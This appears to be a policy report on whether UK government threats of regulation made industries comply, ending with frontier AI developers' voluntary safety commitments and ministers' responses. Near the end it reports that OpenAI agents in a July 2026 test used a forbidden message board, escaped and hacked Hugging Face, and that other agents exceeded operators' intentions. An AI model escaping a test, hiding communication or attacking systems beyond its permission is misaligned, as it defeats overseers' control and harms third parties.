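Internet-connected cameras, toys, doorbells and other household devices often came with the same factory password, such as "admin". In 2016 the Mirai malware used such passwords to take over large numbers of devices and knock popular websites offline. The UK government's March 2018 report, *Secure by Design*, explained that manufacturers had not fixed this themselves because security costs money and delays a launch, buyers cannot easily tell a secure device from an insecure one, and the victims of an attack are usually somebody else.

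Ministers said they would prefer the market to solve the problem of insecure internet-connected consumer products, "but if this does not happen, and quickly," they would look to make the government's guidelines compulsory. They promised to review progress during 2018. The final version, the UK government's *Code of Practice for consumer IoT security* (2018), came out that October. It prioritised three of its thirteen guidelines: no default passwords, a public way to report security flaws, and regular software updates.

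Reporting flaws is the easiest of the three to check from outside, because a company either publishes a contact for security researchers or does not. Panesar, Neve and colleagues (2026), in *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT*, bring together eight years of annual surveys of popular brands:

| Year | Makers with a way to report flaws | Stage of the law |
|---|---|---|
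| 2018 | 9.7% | Code published |
| 2019 | 13.3% | Ministers consult on legislation |
| 2020 | 18.9% | Ministers seek views on detailed proposals |
| 2021 | 21.6% | Ministers decide to legislate |
| 2022 | 27.1% | Parliament passes the Act |
| 2023 | 24.0% | Companies prepare |
| 2024 | 35.6% | Duties in force from 29 April |
| 2025 | 40.5% | First full year of the duties |

The code had little visible effect on most manufacturers. A year after its publication, nearly seven in eight still offered no way to report a flaw. In the *Government response to the call for views* (2021), ministers concluded that parts of the industry "still persist in using out-of-date and dangerous practices" and said they would legislate when parliamentary time allowed.

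Ministers used the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 to turn parts of the three priority guidelines into legal duties by regulation. Manufacturers may not use universal default passwords, must publish a contact for reporting flaws, and must tell buyers how long a device will receive security updates. They do not have to provide updates for any minimum period. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, according to the UK government's *New cyber laws to protect people’s personal tech from hackers*, and a company that continues to break the rules can be fined up to £20,000 a day.

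The rise from 24.0% to 40.5% in two years probably overstates the Act's effect, since the 2023 figure was low partly because the researchers had greatly expanded their sample that year. Between 2022 and 2025 the share rose by about 4.5 points a year, hardly faster than the 4 points a year of 2018 to 2021. The survey also covers manufacturers around the world, including many that may not sell in Britain, and the list changes every year. Only 16 of the 68 companies added in 2025 had a policy.

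The Act's effect is clearer in British shops, since retailers also have duties under it. For 2025, Panesar and colleagues checked the most popular brands at 15 retailers in several countries. At three British retailers, every brand they checked had a way to report flaws. Several manufacturers also mentioned the Act in their new policies. This is reasonable evidence that the law changed what large shops sell, though it covers few brands and the easiest duty to meet. A manufacturer can publish an email address for reports without fixing the flaws.

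There is less sign of enforcement. The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) is responsible for enforcing the device rules, but none of the actions it published for October 2025 to March 2026 comes under them. Those actions concern building products, toys and foaming soap. OPSS may have settled cases privately or given priority to products that can choke a child or catch fire.

Ministers carried out this threat, but the first legal duty took effect more than six years after their warning. The voluntary period had some value, because the code contributed to a European technical standard in 2020 and the Act's requirements came from both. Manufacturers therefore had an unusually clear idea of what the law would require, but most still waited for it before complying.

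### Supermarkets: the retailers that refused an ombudsman

The Competition Commission, then the competition regulator, finished a two-year investigation of grocery retailing in April 2008. Suppliers had complained that large supermarkets bullied them, and the Commission wanted a stronger supply code with an ombudsman to enforce it. It could impose the code, but it needed the retailers' agreement to set up the ombudsman (Competition Commission, *CC consults on Ombudsman plan*, 2009). In July 2008 the government said it would consider creating the ombudsman itself if talks with the retailers failed.

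The talks failed after 14 months, according to the trade magazine Convenience Store. The Irish Times reported in August 2009 (*UK grocers' ombudsman sought*) that Marks & Spencer, Waitrose and Aldi supported the ombudsman, but most large retailers did not. Opponents argued that shoppers would end up paying the added costs. The Groceries Supply Code of Practice came into force in February 2010 without a dedicated enforcer, so a supplier with a serious grievance had to challenge one of its biggest customers directly.

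Refusing was a sensible gamble for the retailers that relied most on hard bargaining. Ministers had promised only to consider acting, and any law would take years. Parliament created the Groceries Code Adjudicator in 2013, five years after the Commission's report, and ministers did not give it the power to fine until 2015. When the first Adjudicator, Christine Tacon, found in 2016 that Tesco had deliberately delayed payments to suppliers, she could not fine the company because the delays happened before she had that power.

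No comparable survey was done before the Adjudicator existed. In the first annual survey, in 2014, roughly four in five suppliers reported a problem covered by the code within the previous year. By 2025 the share had fallen to 30%. It rose to 32% in 2026, according to the Groceries Code Adjudicator's *High Code compliance maintained as some supplier issues increase* (2026), which drew on more than 2,600 responses about 14 retailers. The most common complaints were about the handling of invoice disputes and the cost of bad sales forecasts.

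The large fall since 2014 began when the code had already been binding for four years, so the enforcer probably caused much of it. However, suppliers choose whether to respond to the confidential survey, and some may still stay quiet for fear of losing a customer. Their scores for individual retailers' compliance also varied widely in 2025, from 66% to 98%, with an average of 93% (the Groceries Code Adjudicator's *GCA survey shows continued improved treatment of grocery suppliers* (2025)).

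Critics think the Adjudicator is too gentle. The UK government's latest *Statutory Review of the Groceries Code Adjudicator* found that the Adjudicator was well regarded but asked the office to consider complaints that it rarely used its investigation powers. Tacon had favoured settling problems in private meetings with retailers, and the survey figures suggest that this worked while she could also investigate and fine them. The current Adjudicator has since opened an investigation into whether Amazon delayed payments to suppliers, according to the Groceries Code Adjudicator's *GCA publishes 2025/26 annual report*.

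### Women on boards: a target that companies met

In February 2011 a review for the government by Lord Davies, a former banker and trade minister, recommended that women hold at least 25% of board seats in FTSE 100 companies, the largest listed in London, by 2015. Women held 12.5% of those seats in 2010, up only about three percentage points since 2004. Davies rejected quotas for the time being but advised the government to reserve the right to impose something stricter if voluntary action failed.

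By October 2015 the figure was 26.1%. The number of FTSE 100 companies with no women on the board had fallen from 21 to none. In the FTSE 250, the next largest group of companies, the share of women had risen from 7.8% to 19.6%. Companies met the demand on time and no quota followed.

Besides the threat of quotas, companies faced pressure from investors and some company chairs, who campaigned for the same change. Researchers also published each company's figures every year, which made it easy to embarrass a board with no women. In 2012 the European Commission proposed a 40% objective for women among non-executive directors, which the British government opposed. This gave companies a reason to show that the voluntary route worked, and ministers a reason to help them.

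The target was also easy to meet, because a board can add a non-executive director, who attends meetings and supervises the managers, without changing who runs the company. In 2015 women held 31.4% of non-executive seats in the FTSE 100 but only 9.6% of executive ones. Critics could fairly say that companies had done what the government measured but much less of what campaigners wanted. Supporters could answer that the target was for boards, and that companies could have responded to a board quota in the same way.

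Women's share of board seats also kept rising after 2015. Later reviews set voluntary targets of 33% for 2020 and 40% for 2025, and the larger listed companies as a group reached 40% early. Directors usually serve for several years, so this gain was harder to reverse than a change in newspaper reporting, and the annual counts continued.

### Online piracy: an unused Act and an untested code

The Digital Economy Act 2010 was meant to make broadband providers act against customers who shared pirated music and films. A copyright owner would report a suspect internet address to the provider, and the provider would write to the customer. Providers would also keep lists of repeat offenders, and the owner could ask a court for their names in order to sue them. If the letters did not reduce piracy enough, ministers could order providers to slow down or suspend customers' connections.

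Parliament passed the Act in the last days before a general election, but the letters could not start until a code was in force. BT and TalkTalk challenged the scheme in a court case that lasted until 2012, and lost on nearly every point. Ofcom published draft codes, but ministers could not settle the rules for sharing the cost, and the expected start date kept moving back.

In 2014 the government backed a voluntary scheme instead. Four large providers began emailing customers in 2017, seven years after the Act. The emails pointed people to legal sources and carried no penalty, and the providers stopped sending them in 2019. Legal streaming spread in the same years, so even a clear fall in piracy would be weak evidence that the emails worked. By the test used for the press, the threat of compulsory letters and suspended connections lapsed, though copyright owners got a weaker version of the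 letters.

The Act's separate power for courts to block pirate sites also went unused. Ofcom advised in 2011 that the power was unlikely to work well, and the High Court ordered BT to block a pirate site that year under an older copyright law. Copyright owners used the older law from then on, and Parliament repealed the power in 2015. A threat can therefore become unnecessary because another law achieves the same end, which a count of lapsed threats would not show.

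Search engines came under pressure next, when the Conservatives promised in their 2015 manifesto to stop them linking to the worst pirate sites. Peers later proposed giving ministers the power to impose a code. In February 2017 Google and Microsoft's Bing agreed a voluntary code with the music and film industries, brokered by the Intellectual Property Office, the government body for copyright and patents. The search companies promised to push sites that repeatedly infringed copyright off the first page of results, with a target date of 1 June 2017.

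The companies signed the 2017 code, and no law on the subject followed. The National Crime Agency tested searches for child abuse images in 2013, but nobody seems to have published a similar full evaluation of whether pirate sites moved down the search results. The code is therefore evidence that a threat can get companies to sign, but we can't tell whether they complied.

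## Which conditions made threats work?

Of the 25 British threats in the table below, nine got companies to comply without a law, seven led to a law and seven lapsed. Threats worked best when the demand was cheap to meet and outsiders could check the result. Deadlines probably helped a little. Reserve powers did worse, although they ought to worry companies more than a minister's warning.

Four of the threats have not appeared earlier in this report. The facts on recycled newsprint, emissions reports and broadband speeds come from *Using regulation as a last resort* (2015), a review by the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds (RSPB). *Designing self- and co-regulation initiatives* (McEntaggart, Etienne and Uddin, 2019) also describes the threat to pub companies, which let pubs to tenants, often on condition that the tenants buy the company's beer.

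A date that ministers kept moving counts as no date. An asterisk marks a case that fits two outcomes.

| Threat | Backstop | Dated trigger | Regulator ready | What anyone measured | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press council, 1952 | Warning (a backbench bill) | No | No | Whether a council existed | Compliance |
| Press council, 1962 | Warning | Two years, proposed | No | Outside members | Compliance |
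| Advertising levy, mid-1970s | Warning | None known | No | Levy payments | Compliance |
| Recycled newsprint, 1993 | Warning | 2000 | No | Recycled share | Compliance |
| Internet hosts, 1996 | Existing criminal law | No | Police | Speed of removal | Compliance |
| Women on boards, 2011 | Warning | 2015 | No | Share of seats | Compliance |
| Abuse images in search results, 2013 | Warning | October 2013 | No | Results for listed terms | Compliance |
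| Broadband filters, 2013 | Warning | End of 2013 and 2014 | No | Customers offered a choice | Compliance |
| Sugar in milk drinks, 2018 | Existing tax | 2020 review | Yes | Average sugar | Compliance |
| Pub companies, from 2004 | Warning | Yes, missed | No | Committee reviews | Law, 2016* |
| Supermarkets, 2008 | Warning | No | No | Nothing until 2014 | Law, 2013 |
| Company emissions reports, 2008 | Reserve power | April 2012 | Existing company law | Share of firms reporting | Law, 2013 |
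| Sugar in soft drinks, 2016 | Announced tax | April 2018 | Yes | Average sugar | Law, 2018* |
| Food advertising, 2017 | Warning | No | Yes | Children's share of the audience | Law, 2026 |
| Social media, 2018 | Warning | No | No | Nothing | Law, 2025 |
| Connected devices, 2018 | Warning | 2018 review | No | Ways to report flaws | Law, 2024 |
| Press council, 1977 | Warning | No | No | Changes to the council | Lapse |
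| Press "last chance", 1990 | Warning | 12 and 18 months | No | Handling of complaints | Lapse* |
| Piracy letters, 2010 | Reserve power | Kept moving | Not yet | Nothing | Lapse |
| Midata, 2011 | Reserve power from 2013 | 2013 review | No | Files offered | Lapse* |
| Section 40, 2013 | Reserve power | No | From 2016 | Which papers joined | Lapse |
| Sugar in food, 2016 | Warning | 2020 | No | Average sugar | Lapse |
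| Pornography age checks, 2017 | Reserve power | Kept moving | Not yet | Nothing | Lapse* |
| Broadband speeds, 2009 | Regulator's powers | No | Ofcom | Mystery shopping | Renewed without result |
| Pirate sites in search results, 2017 | Warning | June 2017 | No | No full results published | Compliance or lapse* |

The soft drinks levy came into force, but most drinks avoid it because producers cut their sugar. Pub companies received repeated warnings before the law arrived, and the press got a second review before ministers dropped the threat. The midata threat lapsed for energy suppliers, while the competition authority imposed a binding order on the nine largest banks. The age checks lapsed in 2019 and returned under a different Act. Depending on how the six asterisked cases are classified, nine to 11 cases ended in compliance, five to nine in laws, and four to eight in lapses.

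### Credibility

According to the bargaining model, companies respond more to threats they believe. Nobody can observe belief directly, but the strength of the backstop is a reasonable substitute:

| Backstop | Compliance | Law | Lapse | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 16 |
| Reserve power | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Existing powers, or a tax in force or announced | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

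Ministers let four of the five reserve powers lapse and used only the one on greenhouse gas emissions. Section 85 of the Climate Change Act 2008 required ministers, by 6 April 2012, either to make companies report their emissions or to explain to Parliament why they had not. The reporting rules applied from October 2013, later than the deadline. None of the other four Acts set ministers a similar deadline.

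One explanation is that passing an Act takes the pressure off ministers, who can point to the new power without using it. The pattern may also be partly an illusion, because forgotten warnings are harder to find than unused powers, which stay on the statute book.

Setting a date seems to have mattered less. Ten of the 14 threats that set one ended in compliance or a law, compared with six of the 11 that did not. Reclassifying a couple of cases would remove most of that gap.

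A threat can also be so certain that companies have no reason to act early. Despite the 2008 Act, only 22% of companies in the FTSE All-Share index reported their emissions in line with official guidance in 2009/10. Most device makers also waited for the law. Among the seven laws, the soft drinks levy is the only clear case of companies acting early.

Governments have also gone ahead with taxes after companies did what they asked. In 1997 the chemical industry promised to cut its energy use per tonne of output by 20% by 2005, hoping to avoid a carbon tax. It met the milestones for the first two years, but the agreement ended when the government introduced the Climate Change Levy in 2001. Makers of milk drinks met their sugar target but will still lose their tax exemption in 2028. Both decisions may have been good policy, but they give the next industry a reason to doubt that compliance will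 be rewarded.

### Conduct that outsiders can check

In all nine cases of compliance, the demand was for something visible, such as a new council, a deleted image or a woman in a board seat. Where the demand was vaguer, companies often signed up but changed little. In 2012, for example, trade associations representing 90% of the payday loan market signed a charter on treating customers fairly. The RSPB reports that a later analysis found lenders breaking 12 of the charter's 14 pledges.

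Ministers can be misled too. In 2012 the business department's annual report presented a stronger code for pub companies as a success achieved without regulation. When MPs asked for evidence of improvement, Vince Cable, the Secretary of State, said he had none and that, as far as he knew, the new code had not yet appeared.

The choice of measure can matter a lot, as it did for supermarkets' plastic bags. In 2008 the big chains agreed to halve the number of single-use bags from its 2006 level by spring 2009. They reported a 48% cut, but that compared only the month of May in each year. Over the full year the cut was 41%, and much of it had happened before the agreement. After the agreement ended, the number rose every year, from 7.2 billion in 2009 to 8.1 billion in 2012. The rise fits the prediction that conduct gets worse when pressure fades, and the cut was easy to reverse.

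A good measure is not enough, however. Officials measured sugar in food in great detail, but the industry still missed its target. Everyone could see which newspapers had joined a recognised regulator, and the large ones refused anyway.

### Few and similar firms

McEntaggart and colleagues conclude that peer pressure works best in industries that are small, similar and closely connected. Their strongest example is the body that US nuclear operators set up after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. It compared their plants' safety records in private meetings, and performance improved. Each operator knew that an accident at another operator's plant could ruin its own business.

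Some British cases fit. Two search companies and four broadband providers could agree quickly, and each could see what the others were doing. In 1995 several suppliers of plastic film began paying to collect the waste from farms, partly to avoid costly legislation, but other suppliers stayed out and undercut their prices. The members' trade association then repeatedly asked the government for a law to support the scheme, even though avoiding legislation had been one reason for starting it. No law came, and the scheme stopped in early 1997.

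But a small industry can also refuse together, as most large supermarkets and national newspapers did. The FTSE 100 met its target for women on boards even though its 100 companies are in unrelated trades. Having few firms seems to help an industry act together, whether to comply or to resist.

### Cost and political power

In 1991 British newspapers promised that 40% of their newsprint would be recycled by 2000. By the end of 1993 the share had barely risen, and the Environment Secretary threatened regulation. The share reached 35% in 1995 and 40% in 1996, four years early. During the same years ministers were threatening newspapers with a privacy law, but newspapers did much less in response.

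The comparison is useful because many of the same publishers faced both threats. Using recycled paper did not affect what newspapers printed, whereas privacy rules could stop them printing stories that sold copies. McEntaggart and colleagues cite European research suggesting that the paper industry recycled more than the PVC industry because recycling paper was profitable. The recycled share was also much easier to measure than intrusion, so comparing the two threats cannot separate the effect of cost from that of ease of measurement.

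Companies resisted more when compliance would reduce their sales. Operators of cigarette vending machines had a voluntary code meant to keep children from using the machines, but children could buy cigarettes from 58% of those tested in 2008–09. The government banned the machines in England in 2011. Food manufacturers and pornography sites had similar reasons to resist.

The effect of political power is harder to test, because an industry may seem powerful only because the threat against it failed. Three of the five threats over press regulation lapsed, compared with four of the other 20. This fits former prime ministers' testimony that they feared the newspapers. But the same newspapers gave way on recycled paper, perhaps because they did not care enough about the issue to resist.

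Industries that eventually lost also gained time by resisting. Every law in the table except the soft drinks levy came about five years or more after the first warning. Pub companies held out for 12 years after a Commons committee called for their code to be revised. A company that profits from the conduct a law would restrict gains from each year of delay, even if it expects to lose eventually.

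### Cases that fit badly

**Women on boards.** Companies met the target on time even though the threat of quotas was weak, so pressure from investors and the ease of complying probably mattered more.

Ofcom's code on broadband speeds met almost every condition for success. The internet providers that signed it served over 95% of broadband customers, Ofcom could impose rules, and it sent mystery shoppers to check compliance. After mixed results in 2009, Ofcom threatened mandatory regulation and then revised the code. But in 2013 its researchers still found high rates of non-compliance with several of the code's main principles, including telling customers that real speeds might be lower than advertised ones. Honest answers could lose a sale, and managers cannot easily supervise every sales call.

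Advertisers have paid the voluntary advertising levy for about half a century, although the bargaining model predicts that such payments will stop once the threat of legislation fades.

From 2006 the Food Standards Agency set voluntary salt targets for 85 types of food. Average salt intake fell from 9.5g a day in 2000–01 to 8.1g in 2011. The 2011 figure was above the 6g goal, and a publicity campaign probably contributed to the fall, but the change was much larger than anything the sugar programme achieved in food. The RSPB's account describes strong pressure on companies and ministers, but no explicit threat of a law.

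### Wider reviews of voluntary schemes

The RSPB assessed 161 voluntary schemes found through web searches in several countries, 47 of them British. It scored each scheme as low (0), medium (0.5) or high (1) on up to three measures: whether companies met the scheme's targets, how ambitious the targets were, and how much of the industry took part. On the first measure, schemes that met up to half of their targets scored low, and those that met more than three quarters scored high.

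All three questions matter, because a scheme can do well on one and still achieve little. In an industry of equally polluting companies, if half promise to cut pollution by 20% and four in five of those do so, while the rest change nothing, the industry's total falls by only 8%.

The RSPB found that 82% of schemes scored low on at least one of meeting targets, ambition and participation. The figure for British schemes was 89%, not significantly different from the 79% elsewhere. Of the schemes it could assess on each criterion, 64% scored low on meeting targets, 78% on ambition and 57% on participation. The RSPB had enough information to assess only 16% of schemes on all three.

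Schemes under a threat of regulation scored 0.40 on average, nearly the same as the 0.41 for schemes that ran alongside regulations or taxes, compared with 0.17 for the rest. The RSPB called this result indicative only. It had information about threats and other policies for only 39% of schemes, so some of the rest may have faced threats that nobody recorded. It usually could not tell whether a scheme had caused the measured changes, and some of its figures came from the companies themselves.

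The RSPB also had a stake in the question, since it campaigns for environmental laws and used the results to argue against the government's principle that regulation should be a last resort. Its scoring could be harsh. A 2005 agreement on grocery waste met two of its three targets, which would normally earn a medium score, but the RSPB scored it low because it missed the most important one. However, the charity published every score and had three academics review a draft. The headline figure is good evidence that many voluntary schemes are weak, but the result on threats is only suggestive.

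McEntaggart and colleagues reviewed about 100 sources and 21 British schemes for the business department. They found that the possibility of a law can motivate companies to set up self-regulation and improve it, but that monitoring without an explicit threat may do more to improve results. They also warned that auditors tend to be more lenient when the companies they check pay them directly or have worked with them for a long time.

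The review's finding on monitoring relies heavily on Short and Toffel's study of American factories under the Clean Air Act. Short also advised on the review and peer-reviewed it. The finding may well be right, but it adds little independent support to the original study. Only one of the reviewed studies was an experiment, and most of the rest looked at schemes after they had started. The review questions how far anyone can generalise from them.

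### The case for regulation without the state

Some writers think that private regulation does not need a government threat at all. The economist Philip Booth (2019), in *Regulation without the state*, a paper for the free-market Institute of Economic Affairs, argues that financial markets produce their own regulators because traders want to deal with people they can trust.

The London Stock Exchange wrote its first rule book in 1812, covering defaults, settlement and disputes. Before that, it had displayed the names of members who failed to pay. Obeying the rules was a burden, but members gained from the exchange's reputation. This worked because the exchange could exclude rule-breakers from that benefit. A Royal Commission in 1877–78 thought the exchange's rules could often give quicker and more satisfactory relief than the courts. Booth adds that private regulators can compete, so customers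 can leave a bad one, whereas a state regulator is usually a monopoly and may make things worse.

Some British cases support Booth. The advertising industry created its code before the government acted. After a salmonella scare damaged sales, egg producers introduced the Lion mark in 1998, with compulsory vaccination of hens and independent audits. The government had publicised its concerns about salmonella but apparently had not threatened a law. The mark now covers about 85% of British eggs, and in 2017 the Food Standards Agency told vulnerable people they could eat Lion eggs raw or lightly cooked.

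Booth admits that private regulation may work badly when the costs fall on people outside the market. It can also encourage cartels, lack enforcement powers, and fail to develop where customers do not notice a problem. He calls the record of the International Swaps and Derivatives Association, which writes standard contracts for derivatives, "faultless" during the financial crisis. The contracts may have worked as written, but the US government still had to rescue the insurer AIG, which had sold far more protection than it could pay for.

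The exception for outsiders covers many of the threats in the table. A family that reporters harass is usually not the newspaper's customer, and the victims of a hacked camera are rarely its owners. Egg buyers, by contrast, can punish a bad producer directly. Booth's argument therefore explains well why some industries regulate themselves without a threat, but it gives little reason to expect this where people other than customers bear the harm.

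### Limits of the evidence

The 25 threats are well-documented cases, not a random sample. Inquiries, court cases and parliamentary debates left records of the failures, while an industry that changed after a phone call from an official left almost none. This probably makes threats look less effective than they are. Failed schemes can also go unrecorded. The National Audit Office's *Using alternatives to regulation to achieve policy objectives* (2014) found that departments had done little to assess whether alternatives to regulation worked, and that few of the policy officials its team met knew what an "alternative" was.

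The rows are not independent either. Five concern press regulation, and the outcome of one threat affected how seriously publishers took the next. Several rows depend on judgement, such as whether a press council without outside members counts as compliance. There are too few cases to separate the effects of conditions that tend to occur together, such as a demand that costs little to meet and compliance that is easy to measure.

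Very few cases have a comparison group. The best comparison is between sugar in drinks and sugar in food, and another involves plastic bags. Wales introduced a small compulsory charge in October 2011, and bag use there fell by almost 80% over the following year, while the UK total rose slightly in 2012. Shoppers in Wales were presumably similar to those in the rest of the UK, so the charge almost certainly caused most of the difference. This is strong evidence that a compulsory charge worked better than a voluntary agreement that had ended, but it does not show what a credible threat of the charge would have achieved.

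## What stands behind frontier AI developers' commitments in the UK?

As of early December 2026, no UK law obliges frontier AI developers to publish a safety policy, hold back a dangerous system or let the government test their models. The main developers have promised to do all three. Labour promised binding rules for these companies in 2024, but ministers never introduced a bill to create them, and on 6 December 2026 the business secretary argued against making tests compulsory. Developers' main incentives to keep their promises are publicity and the wish to stay on good terms with the government's testers. There is also one legal power that ministers have not used, and another in a bill that Parliament has not yet passed.

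### What developers promised

In November 2023 the British government hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Several governments and a group of developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, agreed that governments should help test new models before and after release. In Britain the new AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025, took on the testing. The published statement did not specify how long testers would have with a model, how much of it they would see, or what would happen if a company refused.

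The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced a fuller text called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies signed it at first, and four more joined later. Each company promised to:

- publish a safety framework before the following summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025;
- set thresholds in the framework, meaning levels of severe risk that it would consider intolerable without adequate safeguards;
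- explain what it would do if a model reached a threshold and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy the model at all;
- be open about how it was applying the framework, apart from details that were commercially sensitive or would themselves increase the risk.

Only the first promise had a date, so it is the easiest to check. The promise to hold back a model matters most for safety, but each company sets its own thresholds for doing so and can change them later.

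### Which promises they kept

In May 2024 the Commons science committee found that the institute had been unable to get access to some developers' models for testing before release. Rowe, in *MPs on AI*, reports that the MPs considered this a breach of the Bletchley agreement and wanted the next government to name the companies that had refused. The committee could not make the companies explain themselves, and an election followed weeks later.

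Access then improved. AISI and its American counterpart published joint pre-release tests of an Anthropic model in November 2024 and an OpenAI model the following month. In May 2026 a minister told MPs that AISI had "engaged with all the frontier companies" before they deployed their models, including Anthropic's Mythos, according to the debate record on Westminster Brief. "Engaged" could mean anything from a conversation to weeks of testing, and AISI does not appear to publish a list of the models it asked for but did not get.

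The government still had no guarantee of access that autumn. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, described weeks of work with the companies and the US government to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement to Parliament on 12 October. He also confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The government would not need to negotiate for access it had a right to, so the statement is good evidence of how much AISI depends on the consent of the companies and the US government.

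The best-known count of safety frameworks comes from METR, a research group that tests AI models. In March 2025, a month after the Paris deadline, it listed 12 of the 20 Seoul signatories as having published one. The 12 included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, so most of the leading American developers had met the demand. Signatories missing from the list included Mistral, Samsung and the Chinese company Zhipu.

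The count is a poor guide to quality. It includes xAI, whose framework was a draft that did not apply to any model then in use. The company missed its own May 2025 deadline for the final version, as the Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out, and published it that August.

Critics have also accused companies of publishing safety reports late or not at all. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled experimental, without a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities and safety tests. It published a short one about three weeks later. That August, 60 British MPs and peers signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promises. Google replied that it was keeping them and that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks. The MPs and peers were right about the purpose of the commitments, since a report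 published after a model's release cannot inform the decision to release it. Google could fairly answer that companies promised at Seoul to report a model's capabilities and limits, but not by any particular date.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a separate safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Nobody outside the company had the authority to decide whether that classification was correct.

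Anthropic withdrew a promise of its own that went further than most. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told *Time* that stopping while competitors carried on would help nobody. The argument has some force, because a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. But competition was just as foreseeable in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. Anthropic faced no legal consequence in Britain for the change, because the promise had never been binding.

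### The AI bill that ministers kept postponing

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that July repeated the idea but did not name a bill. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said he would legislate within the next year to make the companies' voluntary agreements binding and to give AISI independence from ministers.

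In February 2025 the *Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed the bill until the summer, partly to stay in line with the new Trump administration. By June it was reporting a further delay of at least a year, because ministers now wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright. In September 2026 it reported that a plan to make testing before release compulsory was no longer going ahead. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing published that October, confirms that the government had introduced no legislation on the subject.

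This legislative threat was unusual because ministers at first promised a law for the most powerful models regardless of how developers behaved, so a developer could not hope to avoid the law by keeping its commitments. With each postponement, developers also had less reason to expect a law at all.

Parliament did give ministers one relevant power in the meantime. According to Rough, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets them make regulations on AI safety, particularly about harm from illegal AI-generated content. They had not used it by mid-October. This reserve power is aimed mainly at what AI systems produce, so it would be an awkward basis for rules on testing models before release.

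### The copyright code that nobody could agree

Ministers had already made a more conventional threat to the AI industry, over copyright. Developers train their models on large amounts of text, images and music, much of which other people own. In March 2023 the government asked the Intellectual Property Office to broker a code of practice to make it easier for developers to license this material while protecting the people who made it. The government wanted the code by that summer and warned that legislation might follow if the two sides could not agree.

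The office brought rights holders and AI companies together in a working group. In February 2024 ministers announced that the group could not agree an effective voluntary code. The government had threatened legislation if this happened, but no law followed. In December 2024 the Labour government began a new consultation, in which it favoured letting developers train on copyright works unless the owner objected. Musicians, writers and film-makers campaigned hard against this. By the test used for the other cases, the 2023 threat lapsed.

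The Intellectual Property Office had succeeded in 2017, when it got Google and Microsoft to sign a code on search engines and pirate sites. Copyright owners were then asking fairly little of the search companies, but a deal in 2023 would have required developers to pay for material that many of them were already using. Rights holders also had little reason to compromise, because they believed existing law was on their side.

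The unsettled copyright law became an argument against an AI bill. At Labour's 2026 conference Narayan said Britain had effectively banned superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities, because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, put the claim to lawyers, and John Buyers of CMS thought Narayan was overstating it. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit from the owners but is unlikely to be committing a crime.

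The claim also has little to do with the models that British people use, because companies train them elsewhere. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London but dropped its complaint about training after accepting there was no evidence the training had taken place in the UK.

### Ministers respond to a summer of incidents

In July 2026 several OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke out of a test. They had been communicating through a message board they were not supposed to use, and they hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient and what duty companies had to report such incidents (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

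Three days later, Narayan told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all reported cases of agents going beyond what their operators intended. AISI's inclusion makes it harder to draw a simple line between careless companies and careful public testers. A week after that, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) for a single AI regulator with enforcement powers.

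Narayan set out the government's plans in a written statement on 12 October. He accepted that "we cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks of their own products. He announced more use of AI in the government's own cyber defences, plans for responding when agents cause serious harm, and work on ways to verify developers' claims. None of these measures put a duty on developers. He also raised the possibility of strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already in the House of Lords.

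The same day, Narayan used much stronger language in public. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) quotes him as saying "We will legislate wherever necessary". He also told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." This came closer to a conventional legislative threat than anything in the 2024 manifesto, because it combined a demand with a warning. But he did not say what would make a law necessary, when it might come, or who would judge whether a company had its risks under control.

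### Whom the cyber bill covers

The government tabled a new clause on AI agents for the bill on 19 October, and the Lords agreed it a week later. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government wants the clause so it can learn how cyber incidents involving AI happen and prevent them from happening again. Regulations and a consultation with industry are to follow, so the clause gives ministers a power but does not itself impose detailed duties.

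The bill amends the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018. These set security rules for operators of essential services in energy, health, transport, drinking water and digital infrastructure, and for some digital service providers, as a minister explained to MPs (Westminster Brief). The bill adds data centres, companies that manage other organisations' IT, and critical suppliers (MLex's *UK cyber bill document sets out proposed changes to NIS framework* (2026)). Training a frontier model does not put a company in any of these groups.

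A developer can still come within the regime as a critical supplier. A water company might, for example, use an American developer's AI agent to help run its pumps. Under the bill as the government first introduced it, a regulator could designate the developer if it supplied the water company directly and relied on network and information systems to do so, and if a failure in those systems could disrupt the water service badly enough to affect the economy or daily life. Once designated, the developer would have duties under the regime, and regulations under the new clause could add to them.

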